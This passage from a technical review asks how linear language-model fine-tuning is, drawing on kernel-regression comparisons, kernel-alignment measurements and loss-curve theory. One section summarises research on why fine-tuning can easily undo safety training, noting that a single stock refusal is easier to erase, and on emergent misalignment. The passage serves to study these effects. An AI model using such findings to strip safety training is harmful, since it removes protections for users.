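| SST-2 | film review sentiment | 89.0 | 88.3 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| SST-5 | the same, in five grades | 44.6 | 43.6 | 53.5 | 49.8 |
| MR | film review sentiment | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| CR | product review sentiment | 93.3 | 93.2 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| MPQA | polarity of short phrases | 83.3 | 76.4 | 88.5 | 84.4 |
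| Subj | subjective or objective | 88.5 | 88.6 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| TREC | type of question | 80.3 | 56.0 | 97.2 | 88.2 |
| AG News | news topic | 84.2 | 82.1 | 89.9 | 88.4 |
| MNLI | entailment, three answers | 59.2 | 53.0 | 78.4 | 67.4 |
| SNLI | entailment, three answers | 65.7 | 57.8 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| QNLI | whether a text answers a question | 62.1 | 60.1 | 81.9 | 76.1 |
| RTE | entailment, two answers | 60.0 | 60.0 | 76.3 | 74.2 |
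| MRPC | paraphrase | 73.9 | 73.4 | 89.2 | 80.7 |
| QQP | duplicate questions | 62.1 | 58.2 | 75.2 | 72.0 |

With 16 examples per class, the kernel comes within a point of fine-tuning on SST-2 but falls 24 points short on TREC. On MR it does slightly better than fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues suggest that kernel regression handles noisy gradients better because it can give unusual examples less weight.

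### How demanding the thresholds are

The 90% threshold is easy to meet when the pretrained model does well on the task. On CR, the pretrained model scores 86.2% without fine-tuning, while the threshold with 16 examples is 84.0%, so a substitute that learned nothing would meet it. On SST-2, the pretrained model scores 79.0%, just below the threshold of 80.1%.

The share of fine-tuning's improvement that the kernel achieves is a more informative measure. This share is 93% on SST-2 with 16 examples and 98% on MRPC. On MPQA, the kernel's average score is 92% of the fine-tuned model's, which is above the threshold, but the kernel achieves only 54% of the improvement. It achieves the same share on TREC, where it clearly fails.

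The linearization test already uses improvement, but half is a low bar. In the two-weight model with equal starting weights, the linearized model still predicts half of the change in output when both weights have tripled. By then the kernel is nine times its original size. The measured shares are more useful than the pass mark. These are the accuracies for Adam with 64 examples per class:

| Task | Pretrained | Post-hoc linearized | Fine-tuned | Share of improvement |
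|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 86.2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 104% |
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% |
| MR | 71.9 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 93% |
| SST-5 | 32.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 65% |
| QNLI | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26% |

The three two-class sentiment tasks would pass a much stricter test, but SST-5, which has the same kind of input and five classes, would fail at a threshold of 70%.

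The limit on kernel change is the loosest of the three. A kernel would pass even if all its entries grew to 2.9 times their original size or shrank to zero. The measure also differs little between tasks where the linearized model succeeded and tasks where it failed. With Adam and 16 examples per class, the sign-based kernel changed by 0.45 on SST-2 and 0.52 on MNLI. Yet the linearized model came close to fine-tuning on SST-2, while on MNLI it scored 43.6%, worse than the pretrained model's 48.1%. If the kernel had stayed fixed throughout training, the linearized model would not have failed this way, so passing this test is weak evidence of fixed features.

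### What equal accuracy can show

If kernel regression is as accurate as fine-tuning, then the pretrained gradients contain enough information to do the task that well without new features, though fine-tuning may still have changed the features.

On AG News with 16 examples per class, Adam fine-tuning reached 84.0% and regression with the asymmetric sign-based kernel reached 83.6%, but the Adam runs did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. The kernel's success suggests that a very small learning rate could solve the task, but they used the rate with the best validation score, which was larger. This explanation is plausible because Rofin and colleagues found more feature drift at higher learning rates. Repeating the linearization test at several learning rates would check it directly.

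Malladi and colleagues also tuned the kernel regression, using a validation set to choose among five regularization strengths and five ways of scaling the labels, one of which ignored the pretrained model's outputs. A match therefore means that some predictor built from the pretrained gradients does as well as fine-tuning, but that predictor may not be the one lazy training would have produced.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of agreement. Two models that are both 90% accurate on a two-class task can disagree on as many as 20% of the examples. Final accuracy doesn't measure how a model changed during training, either. When the starting output is small, the two-weight model learns slowly at first, while its linearized version learns fastest at the start, but both reach the same output.

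The kernel's results are stronger evidence when it clearly fails, which suggests that fine-tuning was nonlinear, than when it succeeds, which suggests that fine-tuning was lazy. But the regression method can also cause a failure. On TREC with 16 examples per class, the asymmetric kernel scored 22.7%, below the pretrained model's 27.4%, while the symmetric version scored 58.1%. Malladi and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to the unusual method needed to solve the asymmetric problem.

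### The role of the prompt

To see what the prompt contributes, Malladi and colleagues repeated the comparison without it, using a new classifier head that they trained alone before computing the kernel or fine-tuning the whole model. Removing the prompt widened the kernel's gap behind SGD fine-tuning from about 3 points to up to 16 on some tasks.

The 16-point gap, from QQP with 64 examples per class, is not very reliable because the kernel's score there had a spread of 19 points across training sets. But the gap was also larger without a prompt on CR (10.1 points, versus 0.6 with one) and SST-2 (7.9 versus 0.5).

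With 512 examples per class, the prompt hardly affects fine-tuning on many tasks but still makes a large difference to kernel regression. On MNLI, fine-tuning reached 78.4% with a prompt and 77.8% without one, while kernel regression reached 67.4% with a prompt and 57.6% without one. This is good evidence that fine-tuning without a prompt does something on MNLI that kernel regression cannot do with fixed pretrained gradients.

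A prompt doesn't always help the kernel. The prompt for TREC puts a blank and a colon before the question, and the model fills the blank with a word such as "Location" or "Number". The kernel did better without this prompt at every training set size. With 512 examples per class, it scored 93.3% without the prompt and 88.2% with it.

The wording matters too. With 16 examples per class, Malladi and colleagues compared their hand-written prompts with ones from an automatic search and with "null prompts", which add a blank after the text and nothing else. On SST-2 the results were:

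| Prompt | SGD fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written ("It was" and a blank) | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| From automatic search | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Null prompt | 88.1% | 78.3% |

Removing two words from the prompt lowered the kernel's score by ten points and fine-tuning's by less than one. The kernel's drop was smaller on MR (6.0 points) and CR (1.5 points). On RTE and QQP, the kernel did about as well as fine-tuning even with a null prompt, although both scored poorly.

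### The failures on entailment

In an entailment task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. The prompts for MNLI and SNLI put a blank between the sentences, to be filled with "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". Malladi and colleagues point out that "Maybe" makes the result ungrammatical. In QNLI, the first text is often a question that has no yes-or-no answer. They offer a similar explanation for MPQA, whose examples are often one or two words long and do not fit a prompt written for whole sentences.

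These explanations follow their theorem on natural tasks, in which a good prompt makes the new task a special case of pretraining. But the explanations came after the results, and the experiments with different prompts did not include MNLI, SNLI, MPQA or TREC. On QNLI, the kernel scored 2.0 points below SGD fine-tuning with both the automatically found prompt and the hand-written one.

The theorem also does not predict which entailment tasks the kernel fails on. The pretrained model scores 48.1% on MNLI and 49.8% on SNLI, well above chance with three possible answers, yet the kernel does poorly on both. On QNLI and RTE, where the pretrained model is barely better than guessing, the kernel often comes close to fine-tuning. If a good start made training lazy, the kernel should come closer to fine-tuning on MNLI and SNLI than on QNLI and RTE. Malladi and colleagues call this a deeper mystery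 and leave it open.

### More training examples

On most tasks, the kernel falls further behind fine-tuning as the training set grows. Excluding TREC, fine-tuning with SGD beat the kernel by an average of 2.3 points with 16 examples per class, 3.1 with 64 and 4.1 with 512. The gap grew from 0.5 to 8.5 points on MRPC and from 6.2 to 11.0 on MNLI, but shrank from 24.3 to 9.0 on TREC. With TREC included, the average gap grew much less, from 3.9 points to 4.0 and then 4.4.

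The kernel also tended to change more when there was more data. As the number of examples per class increased from 16 to 64, the average relative change in the SGD kernel rose from 0.39 to 0.66 on SST-2, from 0.60 to 1.04 on Subj and from 0.65 to 1.41 on MRPC. It fell on MPQA and AG News.

This is some evidence that larger datasets make fine-tuning less linear, but the runs with more data were also longer, because the number of training steps was 32 times the number of examples. Training on a two-class task took 1,024 steps with 16 examples per class and 32,768 steps with 512. Training on the smaller dataset for as many steps as the larger one would separate the two effects.

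The linearized model's share of the improvement did not change consistently with training set size. With Adam, it fell from 53% to 40% on QNLI between 16 and 64 examples per class, but on MNLI and SNLI it rose from below zero to the low positive values in the table above. These datasets are tiny compared with the thousands or millions of examples developers use in post-training, so neither trend is strong evidence about runs of that size.

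### Linearizing after training or before it

Post-hoc linearization and linearized training can lead to opposite conclusions about the same task. When ordinary training raises the output of the two-weight model from 0.01 to 1.01, the linear expansion around the initial weights, evaluated at the final weights, predicts only 18% of the change. Linearized training fits the target perfectly by moving each weight from 0.1 to 5.1, but those weights would give an output of 26 in the original model. Successful linearized training shows that a linear solution exists, while post-hoc linearization tests whether ordinary training found one.

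Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tried both post-hoc linearization and linearized training on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned three sizes of the model on eight image classification tasks, including recognizing car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Post-hoc linearization made the models much less accurate, which they took as clear evidence that fine-tuning had not been linear. Linearized training, however, came close to the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning in most cases.

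They also added up the task vectors of all eight tasks and reported the combined model's accuracy, both as it stood and relative to the single-task models. Dividing one by the other gives rough single-task averages:

| CLIP model | Pretrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Post-hoc linearized | Linearized training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 48% | 93% | 70% | 90% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55% | 94% | 76% | 95% |
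| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 64% | 96% | 84% | 95% |

On these rough figures, the post-hoc linearized model achieves about half of the fine-tuned model's improvement for the smallest model and 60% for the largest. The two larger models would pass the linearization test of Malladi and colleagues, so the two papers' conclusions differ partly because they use different thresholds for counting fine-tuning as near-linear.

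The linearized models relied on pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights instead, the smallest linearized model averaged only 27.8% on single tasks. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that pretraining greatly improves the kernel.

Adding task vectors can work even when fine-tuning is not near-linear. For the smallest CLIP model, adding the eight ordinary task vectors gave an accuracy of 71.4%, but using the same vectors in the linear expansion gave only 57.1%, so the nonlinear part contributed to the combined model's success. The success of adding task vectors in GPT-Neo is therefore only weak evidence that its fine-tuning was near-linear. Linearized training gave the best combined model, at 76.5%.

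### Adapters on larger language models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) linearized much larger models, with up to 34 billion weights, in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*. They trained adapters, including LoRA, on ten text datasets treated as classification tasks, then compared the fine-tuned outputs with first-order predictions from the starting weights. Averaged over 50 random groups of three tasks, the error was below 1% of the output for ordinary adapters and below 3% for adapters on models stored with reduced numerical precision.

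These numbers can't be compared directly with the much worse ones for RoBERTa and CLIP, because they give the error as a share of the whole output, not of the change that fine-tuning made. If a score rises from 10.0 to 10.1, predicting no change gives an error of only about 1%. So unless fine-tuning changed the outputs by much more than a few percent, the linear model could have an error this small without predicting any of the change.

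Li and colleagues attribute the expansion's accuracy to how little the weights moved, which was 0.12% on average for LoRA on Llama-3-8B. But they divided the adapter's movement by the size of the entire pretrained model. An adapter has few weights, so this percentage can be tiny even if the adapter changes a great deal relative to its own starting values.

They also trained linearized models on the pretrained gradients, compressed to a few hundred dimensions, to predict the loss from real fine-tuning on different combinations of datasets. The predictions were within 5% of the actual losses and took 105 times less computation. This is a harder test than matching accuracy, because loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its choice of answer. But it still compares average results after training, and two different training paths could produce the same averages.

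An earlier study, *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024), found similarly small errors for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The relative squared error was between 0.001% and 0.1%, which corresponds to a relative error of roughly 0.3% to 3%. But the expansion started from a model already trained on all the tasks together, which left little to learn from fine-tuning on a subset. This was an easier case than starting from the pretrained weights.

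### Preference training and generated text

Kernel methods suit classification tasks with only a few possible answers. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) notes that the computation needed for exact kernel regression grows with the cube of the number of examples times the number of classes. A language model that generates text chooses among tens of thousands of words at every position. For 16 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, the full kernel matrix would have 800,000 rows and columns, or 640 billion entries. Approximations can shrink the matrix, for example by using a single output, as Wei and colleagues did.

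Linearized training needs only the product of the output gradients with the current weight change, which software can compute during an ordinary pass through the network without forming the matrix. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) used this approach to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Erdogan trained one model on 6,000 pairs chosen for helpfulness and another on 6,000 chosen for verbosity, each in an ordinary and a linearized version. Linearized training took about 3.5 hours per model, compared with 2.5 for ordinary training.

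On new pairs, the linearized models identified the preferred answer about as well as the ordinary ones. The ordinary helpfulness model gave the preferred answer a higher probability 79.9% of the time, and the linearized one did so 78.6% of the time. For verbosity, the figures were 39.1% and 39.6%, so neither version learned that preference well.

Erdogan also had the models answer 100 prompts and scored the answers with a separate reward model. The ordinary helpfulness model averaged 31.5 for helpfulness in one set of measurements, but 50.5 and 51.3 in two others with the same listed settings. The linearized model averaged 51.8, 54.5 and 51.8. The differences between repeated measurements of the ordinary model are larger than most of the differences between the two methods, so these scores cannot show whether linearized training matches ordinary training on generated text.

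Combining the weight changes gave a clearer sign of nonlinearity. Erdogan added half of the verbosity change to the full helpfulness change. Accuracy on helpfulness pairs stayed at 79.7% for the linearized model but fell to about 40% for the ordinary one, and repeated measurements of the ordinary model agreed to within two points. The ordinary verbosity model had scored 71.0% on the same pairs, so a near-linear model would be unlikely to do this badly when the two changes were added. But neither training run reached the combined weights. The drop in accuracy suggests that the model is strongly nonlinear near those weights, but it is weaker evidence about whether either run was nonlinear along its own path.

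## Measurements of the kernel during fine-tuning of larger models

Comparing the kernel on the same inputs before and during fine-tuning tests its stability more directly than replacing the fine-tuned model with a linear one. But the full kernel of a modern language model is too large to compute. Llama-3-8B outputs scores for about 128,000 possible next tokens at every position, and the gradient of each score has 8 billion entries. Researchers therefore use smaller kernels as substitutes, and the meaning of their results depends on which substitute they use.

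Most of these studies report kernel alignment, the cosine similarity between the two kernel matrices. If every entry of the kernel doubles, alignment stays at 1, whereas the distance that Malladi and colleagues used would show a relative change of 1.

### A kernel built from summed outputs

Wang and colleagues add up all the model's output scores and take the gradient of the sum. If the scores are f₁ to f_D, their kernel is

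K̃(x, x′) = ⟨∇Σfₖ(x), ∇Σfₖ(x′)⟩.

This takes one gradient per input instead of D. Expanding the product gives the standard kernel, Σ⟨∇fₖ(x), ∇fₖ(x′)⟩, plus cross terms between the gradients of different scores. They argue that the cross terms are negligible because these gradients are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.02 on 100 examples.

Small cosines alone do not make the cross terms negligible, because there are D − 1 cross terms for every standard term. With 128,000 scores and gradients of similar length, an average cosine of 0.02 would make the cross terms together about 2,500 times as large as the standard ones, unless positive and negative terms cancel. The theory assumes that they cancel, by treating the rows of the output head as independent random vectors with mean zero. In a direct comparison across four models and four subject areas, the rank correlation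 between the entries of the two kernels was between 0.957 and 0.999, so the kernels order pairs of inputs in much the same way. They could still change by different amounts during training.

The summed kernel can also be a poor guide to predictions, because next-word probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. It measures how much pushing all the scores of one input in the same direction changes the total score of another, but the cross-entropy loss never pushes them that way. The summed kernel is informative about predictions only if the gradients of different scores barely interact and behave alike, as they do in very wide random networks.

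Wang and colleagues trained with LoRA for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and computed this kernel after each one. The table gives its cosine similarity to the initial kernel, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Llama3-8B-Instruct, epoch 1 | Llama3-8B-Instruct, epoch 10 | Qwen3-8B, epoch 1 | Qwen3-8B, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial sentiment | 0.9793 | 0.9991 | 0.9991 | 0.9973 |
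| Medical questions | 0.9991 | 0.9938 | 0.9992 | 0.9789 |
| Legal entailment | 0.9997 | 0.9994 | 0.9994 | 0.9991 |
| Depression diagnosis | 0.9996 | 0.9983 | 0.9995 | 0.9978 |

All but two of the averages are above 0.99. In Llama's financial runs, the average was 0.979 after the first epoch, with a standard deviation of 0.028, and rose to 0.999 after the second. Two runs at 0.999 and one at 0.94 would produce the first-epoch figures, in which case the kernel in one run turned well away from its starting direction and then back. Qwen's average on medical questions was 0.992 after nine epochs and fell to 0.979 after the tenth.

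They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and with IA3, which trains only a set of multipliers for the model's activations. For this they used 100 fixed inputs from the financial task. After ten epochs, the similarities were:

| Model | LoRA | IA3 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.9991 | 0.9988 | 0.9961 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9975 | 1.0000 | 0.9853 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.9989 | 0.9999 | 0.9979 |
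| Hermes3-8B | 0.9915 | 0.9992 | 0.9883 |

High kernel similarity is not unique to low-rank adapters. But full fine-tuning rotated the kernel the most in all four models, so the adapter results probably somewhat overstate how stable the kernel is during full fine-tuning.

Training Llama for 50 epochs left the similarity above 0.997 at learning rates of 0.0002 and 0.002, and training diverged at 0.02. The tenfold increase from 0.0002 to 0.002 made almost no difference, whereas Rofin and colleagues found clearly more feature drift at higher rates. They used different models, data and measures, so the results need not conflict. The summed kernel may also be insensitive to the changes they saw.

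### A check against kernel regression

Wang and colleagues supported their measurements with kernel regression on 1,000 examples per subject area. It reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy in all three areas they tested, which they took as further evidence that a fixed kernel describes fine-tuning well. Adding the pretrained model's average accuracy on the same tasks changes the picture:

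| Area | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 72.5% | 77.3% | 71.6% |
| Law | 58.9% | 52.4% | 54.5% |
| Depression diagnosis | 78.8% | 85.1% | 88.4% |

In finance, fine-tuning improved on the pretrained model but kernel regression did not. In law, both fine-tuning and kernel regression did worse than the pretrained model. Only the depression diagnosis result shows that kernel regression learned the task. The comparison is rough because the pretrained and fine-tuned models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while kernel regression treated each task as plain classification. Even so, these scores are weak evidence that the kernel stays fixed during fine-tuning.

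The legal results also show that a model's behaviour can change while its kernel stays stable. Fine-tuning Llama on legal data lowered its accuracy on ContractNLI, a test of reasoning about contracts, from 59.9% to 41.1%, while the kernel similarity in the legal runs stayed above 0.999. This is compatible with lazy training, which can change outputs greatly without changing the kernel.

### Why a kernel that only grows acts like a fixed one

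The theorem of Wang and colleagues rests on splitting the kernel at time t into two parts:

K_t = aK₀ + R.

Here aK₀ is the multiple of the initial kernel closest to K_t, and R is the remainder, which is perpendicular to K₀ when each matrix is treated as a vector. If R is zero and a is 2, the outputs respond to any given errors exactly as they would under K₀ with twice the learning rate. If R stays zero while a changes during the run, the effect is the same as applying a learning-rate schedule to a fixed kernel.

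When R is not zero, the outputs on the new clock follow K₀ plus an error caused by R/a. If the cosine similarity is S, the norm of R/a is √(1 − S²)/S times the norm of K₀, which is the tangent of the angle between the two kernels. The theorem replaces this with the slightly larger √(2ε)/(1 − ε), where 1 − ε is the lowest similarity during the run. The resulting error bounds are larger than the similarities might suggest:

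| Lowest similarity | Error bound |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.985 | 18% |
| 0.92 | 43% |

The bound depends on the lowest similarity during a run, so the similarity at the end can be misleading. In the comparison of training methods, Llama's LoRA run had a similarity of 0.959 after the first epoch and 0.999 after the tenth. Its bound is therefore 30%, not the 4% that the final similarity would give. Wang and colleagues measured the kernel only at the end of each epoch, so it could have turned further in between.

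These percentages apply to how fast the outputs change at each moment. They do not bound the difference in final outputs, because errors in the same direction can add up over a run. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent with infinitesimal steps.

### A kernel built from hidden states

In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen saved memory by backpropagating through only some of the positions in each text. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B by backpropagating through the last 100 positions and compared kernels before and after.

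Each entry in Kowsher and Chen's matrices is the inner product of two inputs' hidden states, which are the vectors of activations at a given layer and position. The entries contain no output gradients. If training changed only the output head, the inner products of the final hidden states would be exactly the neural tangent kernel. These inner products correspond to P in Tomihari and Sato's decomposition, the part of the kernel that comes from the head. But Kowsher and Chen also trained the layers below the head, and their matrices leave out F, the part of the kernel that comes from those layers.

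On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, alignment at five positions in each of four layers ranged from 0.955 to 0.990, with a median of 0.980. The last positions changed least. Alignment was between 0.955 and 0.967 twenty positions from the end.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they measured alignment after each of four epochs:

| After epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
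|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.921 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| Median | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| Highest | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.973 | 0.972 |

Nearly all the change in alignment with the initial kernel came in the first epoch. Between the first and fourth epochs, 19 of the 20 alignments changed by less than 0.002. Kowsher and Chen conclude that the kernel stabilizes after an initial update. That is the most natural reading, but each measurement compares the current kernel only with the initial one, and the kernel could keep changing while that alignment stays the same. Two kernels that each have an alignment of 0.94 with the initial kernel can have an alignment as low as 0.77 with each other. Comparing the kernels after the first and fourth epochs directly would settle this.

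Evidence about whether training is lazy also depends on when the kernel is measured. A model often learns most of a small dataset in the first epoch. Once it fits the data, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs are small and the weights barely move, so the kernel should be stable in either regime. The useful measurement is how far the kernel moved while the outputs were changing. In another experiment with 100 positions, Llama's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 44% to 76%, so there was plenty to learn. Measuring the kernel every few steps during the first epoch would be more informative than training for three more epochs.

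Kowsher and Chen also measured how far the weights moved on BoolQ. In every group of weights, the average change was at most 1.1% of the group's original norm. The attention layers' value and output matrices changed most, by 0.9% to 1.1%, while their query and key matrices changed by 0.2% to 0.5%. Training through all positions instead of ten increased the movement by less than a quarter.

They describe small weight changes as only indirect evidence of near-linear training. The effect of a small change depends partly on how concentrated it is. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with random entries, a change of 1% of the matrix's norm concentrated in a single direction would be about a third as large as the largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. The same change spread over all directions would be far less noticeable.

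Results for 100 positions may not apply to ordinary full fine-tuning, which seems to disturb the model more. After training on ARC-Challenge alone, average accuracy on four other benchmarks fell by 1.5 percentage points with 100 positions and by 6.6 points with full fine-tuning.

### Stable relative influence

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, rely on a weaker condition than a fixed kernel. They study how one training step on an example x_u changes the model's predictions on another example x_o. To first order, the change in the log-probabilities is

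−η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u).

G is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the target. K is the kernel for the model's output scores, a matrix with a row and a column for each possible word. The matrix A converts changes in the scores into changes in log-probabilities and removes any shift that is the same for every word. The formula uses the kernel at the current weights, so it holds for any sufficiently small step. To explain a longer run, they assume that the relative influence of different examples on one another stays roughly the same.

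In his thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) explains that this could mean, for instance, that the influences keep their ranking. If training on question A affects question B more than question C at the start, it should still do so later, even if all the influences have grown.

Preserving the ranking of influences is a weaker condition than keeping the kernel fixed, but it neither implies high alignment nor follows from it. Suppose training on one example influences three others by 10, 9 and 1. If the influences become 10, 2 and 1, the ranking stays the same, but the cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.86. If influences of 10, 1 and 0 become 10, 0 and 1, the similarity is 0.99, but the last two have swapped places.

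Ren illustrates the stability with a network trained on handwritten digits, tracking the norm of the kernel between images of one digit and images of each of the others. The norm measures only the overall strength of the influence, not which answers it makes more likely, so the kernel between two images could change direction without changing the norm.

Ren and Sutherland apply the framework to supervised fine-tuning and preference training of language models. The framework suggests that a supervised model may answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another because a training step on the second question also raises the probability of its answer in response to the first. They also describe a "squeezing effect" in DPO that can make even preferred answers less likely if training continues for too long.

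A small example shows how this can happen without any change in the kernel. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the third. A gradient step on its log-probability lowers its score and raises the other scores in proportion to the answers' current probabilities. If the scores change by −0.99 for the third answer, 0.90 for the first and 0.09 for the second, the new probabilities are 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%, in the original order. The second answer loses more than half its probability although training did not penalize it. If it was the preferred answer, training would have to raise its score enough to offset this loss. Strange behaviour in preference training is therefore not in itself a sign of feature learning.

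### Theories that rely on relative stability

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) use relative stability to explain why later fine-tuning can easily undo safety training. Alignment here means behaviour that meets a standard such as safety, not kernel alignment. They define a model's alignment score as the probability that it produces an acceptable answer, and derive how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes that score.

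The change has two parts. The "driving force" depends on whether the training data look more like the model's acceptable answers or its unacceptable ones. The "rebound force" comes from the model's own predictions, because each step lowers the scores of words in proportion to their current probability. If K is the identity matrix, the rebound force on the next word is

−p₊s₊ + p₋s₋,

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of an acceptable and an unacceptable answer, and s₊ and s₋ are the sums of squared next-word probabilities within each kind of answer. The sum is 1 if all answers of a kind start with the same word and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten words.

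For a model that gives acceptable answers 90% of the time and whose unacceptable answers are spread over ten opening words, the rebound force is −0.89 if all the acceptable answers start with the same word and −0.08 if they are also spread over ten. Safety training that teaches a single stock refusal should therefore be easier to undo, and experiments with more and less varied data agreed with this.

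The formula for a single step works with whatever kernel the model has at that step, but the stability assumption matters when Huang and colleagues explain a sequence of training stages through changes in the model's predictions. For example, they predict that a model whose safety training has been undone will relearn it faster than it first learned it. They found this effect in safety training, sentiment, and emergent misalignment, where narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. They attribute it to a lasting imprint on the model's distribution of answers. But faster relearning could also occur if the first round of training had enlarged the kernel for those examples, and behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

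They cite Ren and Sutherland's tests as evidence of stability. They describe these tests as covering full supervised fine-tuning of base models over limited training lengths, the same conditions as in their own experiments. The tests are therefore a reasonable basis for those experiments, but they don't establish whether stability holds in longer runs or in reinforcement learning.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, extends the assumption further. It cites the same evidence and calls it a reasonable hypothesis that relative influence in post-training resembles that in pretraining. Stability during fine-tuning does not imply this, because a kernel can change greatly during pretraining, as Wei and colleagues found for image networks, and then stay nearly constant.

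### What high alignment can hide

Kernel alignment gives most weight to the largest eigenvalues, because each eigenvalue contributes its square. Suppose a kernel has one eigenvalue of 10, five of 1, and the rest 0, and that training keeps the largest component but moves the five smaller ones to directions where the kernel was zero. The inner product of the two kernels is 100 and the squared norm of each is 105, so their alignment is 100/105, or about 0.95. Yet if the model's remaining errors lie along the old smaller directions, training with the initial kernel would reduce them and training with the new one would not.

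Real kernels can be even more lopsided. Kowsher and Chen calculated an effective rank, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, for the final hidden states of the pretrained Llama-3-8B on 500 inputs. It was 2.4 to 5.2, depending on the position. Llama's kernel is therefore less concentrated by this measure than the example above, which has an effective rank of 1.5, but its smaller eigenvalues were spread over many directions. It took 176 to 199 eigenvalues to account for 95% of the sum. If a kernel has an effective rank of 2.4 and everything outside the largest component is spread evenly over 200 directions, replacing all 200 would leave an alignment of 0.99. At an effective rank of 5.2, it would leave 0.92. These figures are only illustrations, because real eigenvalues are not spread evenly, but they cover much the same range as the reported measurements.

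The largest component may also have little to do with the task. Inputs that share a format and a subject tend to have similar gradients and similar hidden states, and Tomihari found that last-layer activations are often similar even for unrelated prompts. If 100 inputs have gradients of length 1 and every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.5, their kernel has an alignment of 0.995 with a kernel whose entries are all 1, which does not distinguish between inputs at all. Alignments above 0.99 on 100 financial texts are therefore hard to interpret, and a value of 0.92 for hidden states may represent a substantial change.

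Centring the kernel would remove this shared component. This means subtracting the average gradient from each input's gradient, or the average hidden state from each hidden state for a hidden-state kernel, before taking inner products. The kernel with 1 in every entry then becomes zero and no longer resembles the other kernel at all. However, another large component, such as one that reflects text length, could still dominate.

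A more relevant test would apply the initial and current kernels to the model's actual errors at several points in training. It would use the current output derivatives χ to compare K₀χ and K_tχ, the changes in output that the two kernels predict for new inputs. If the predictions point in the same direction throughout, the initial kernel describes learning on that task well, even if the kernel has changed a lot in other ways. This comparison can use all the output scores without building a kernel matrix, because for each set of weights, one backward pass per training batch gives the combined gradient and one forward calculation per new input gives that gradient's effect on the output.

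The smaller components may matter more as training goes on. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann et al., 2026) measured which eigenvalues of the empirical NTK drove the reduction in loss in models of different sizes. Learning moved from the largest eigenvalues to much smaller ones during training, and it reached smaller eigenvalues in larger models. The paper studied how performance scales with model size, not fine-tuning. If fine-tuning follows the same pattern, its later stages depend on the part of the kernel to which alignment is least sensitive.

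## What a near-linear regime predicts about stages in training

Calculating kernels for large models takes a lot of compute, but every training run produces a loss curve. Near-linear training restricts the shape of that curve, so some shapes are evidence that training was not near-linear. The restriction applies only to the training loss, and only for some loss functions, so a model can appear to learn in stages even when its training is exactly linear.

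### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, starting from random values. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which tokens (words or pieces of words) tend to follow which. By step 6,500, it had begun using the position of each token and had learned common sequences of three and four tokens. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. The model became better at using its context as this circuit formed. The researchers found no notable change in the last of the five stages.

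Researchers divided training into stages at the points where an estimate of the model's complexity, plotted against the logarithm of training time, briefly stopped changing. They then checked whether behaviour and internal structure had changed in each stage. This training started from random weights, so it was unlikely to be lazy, but researchers also look for similar patterns in post-training. For example, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long plateaus followed by abrupt rises in the success rate of language models during reinforcement learning.

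### Why a linear model's loss curve is convex

Suppose a model is linear in its weights θ and its loss is a convex function of its outputs, as squared loss and cross-entropy are. The loss L is then also convex in the weights. Under gradient flow, the weights move at velocity −∇L, and differentiating the loss twice with respect to time gives

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖²

d²L/dt² = 2 ∇Lᵀ H ∇L ≥ 0,

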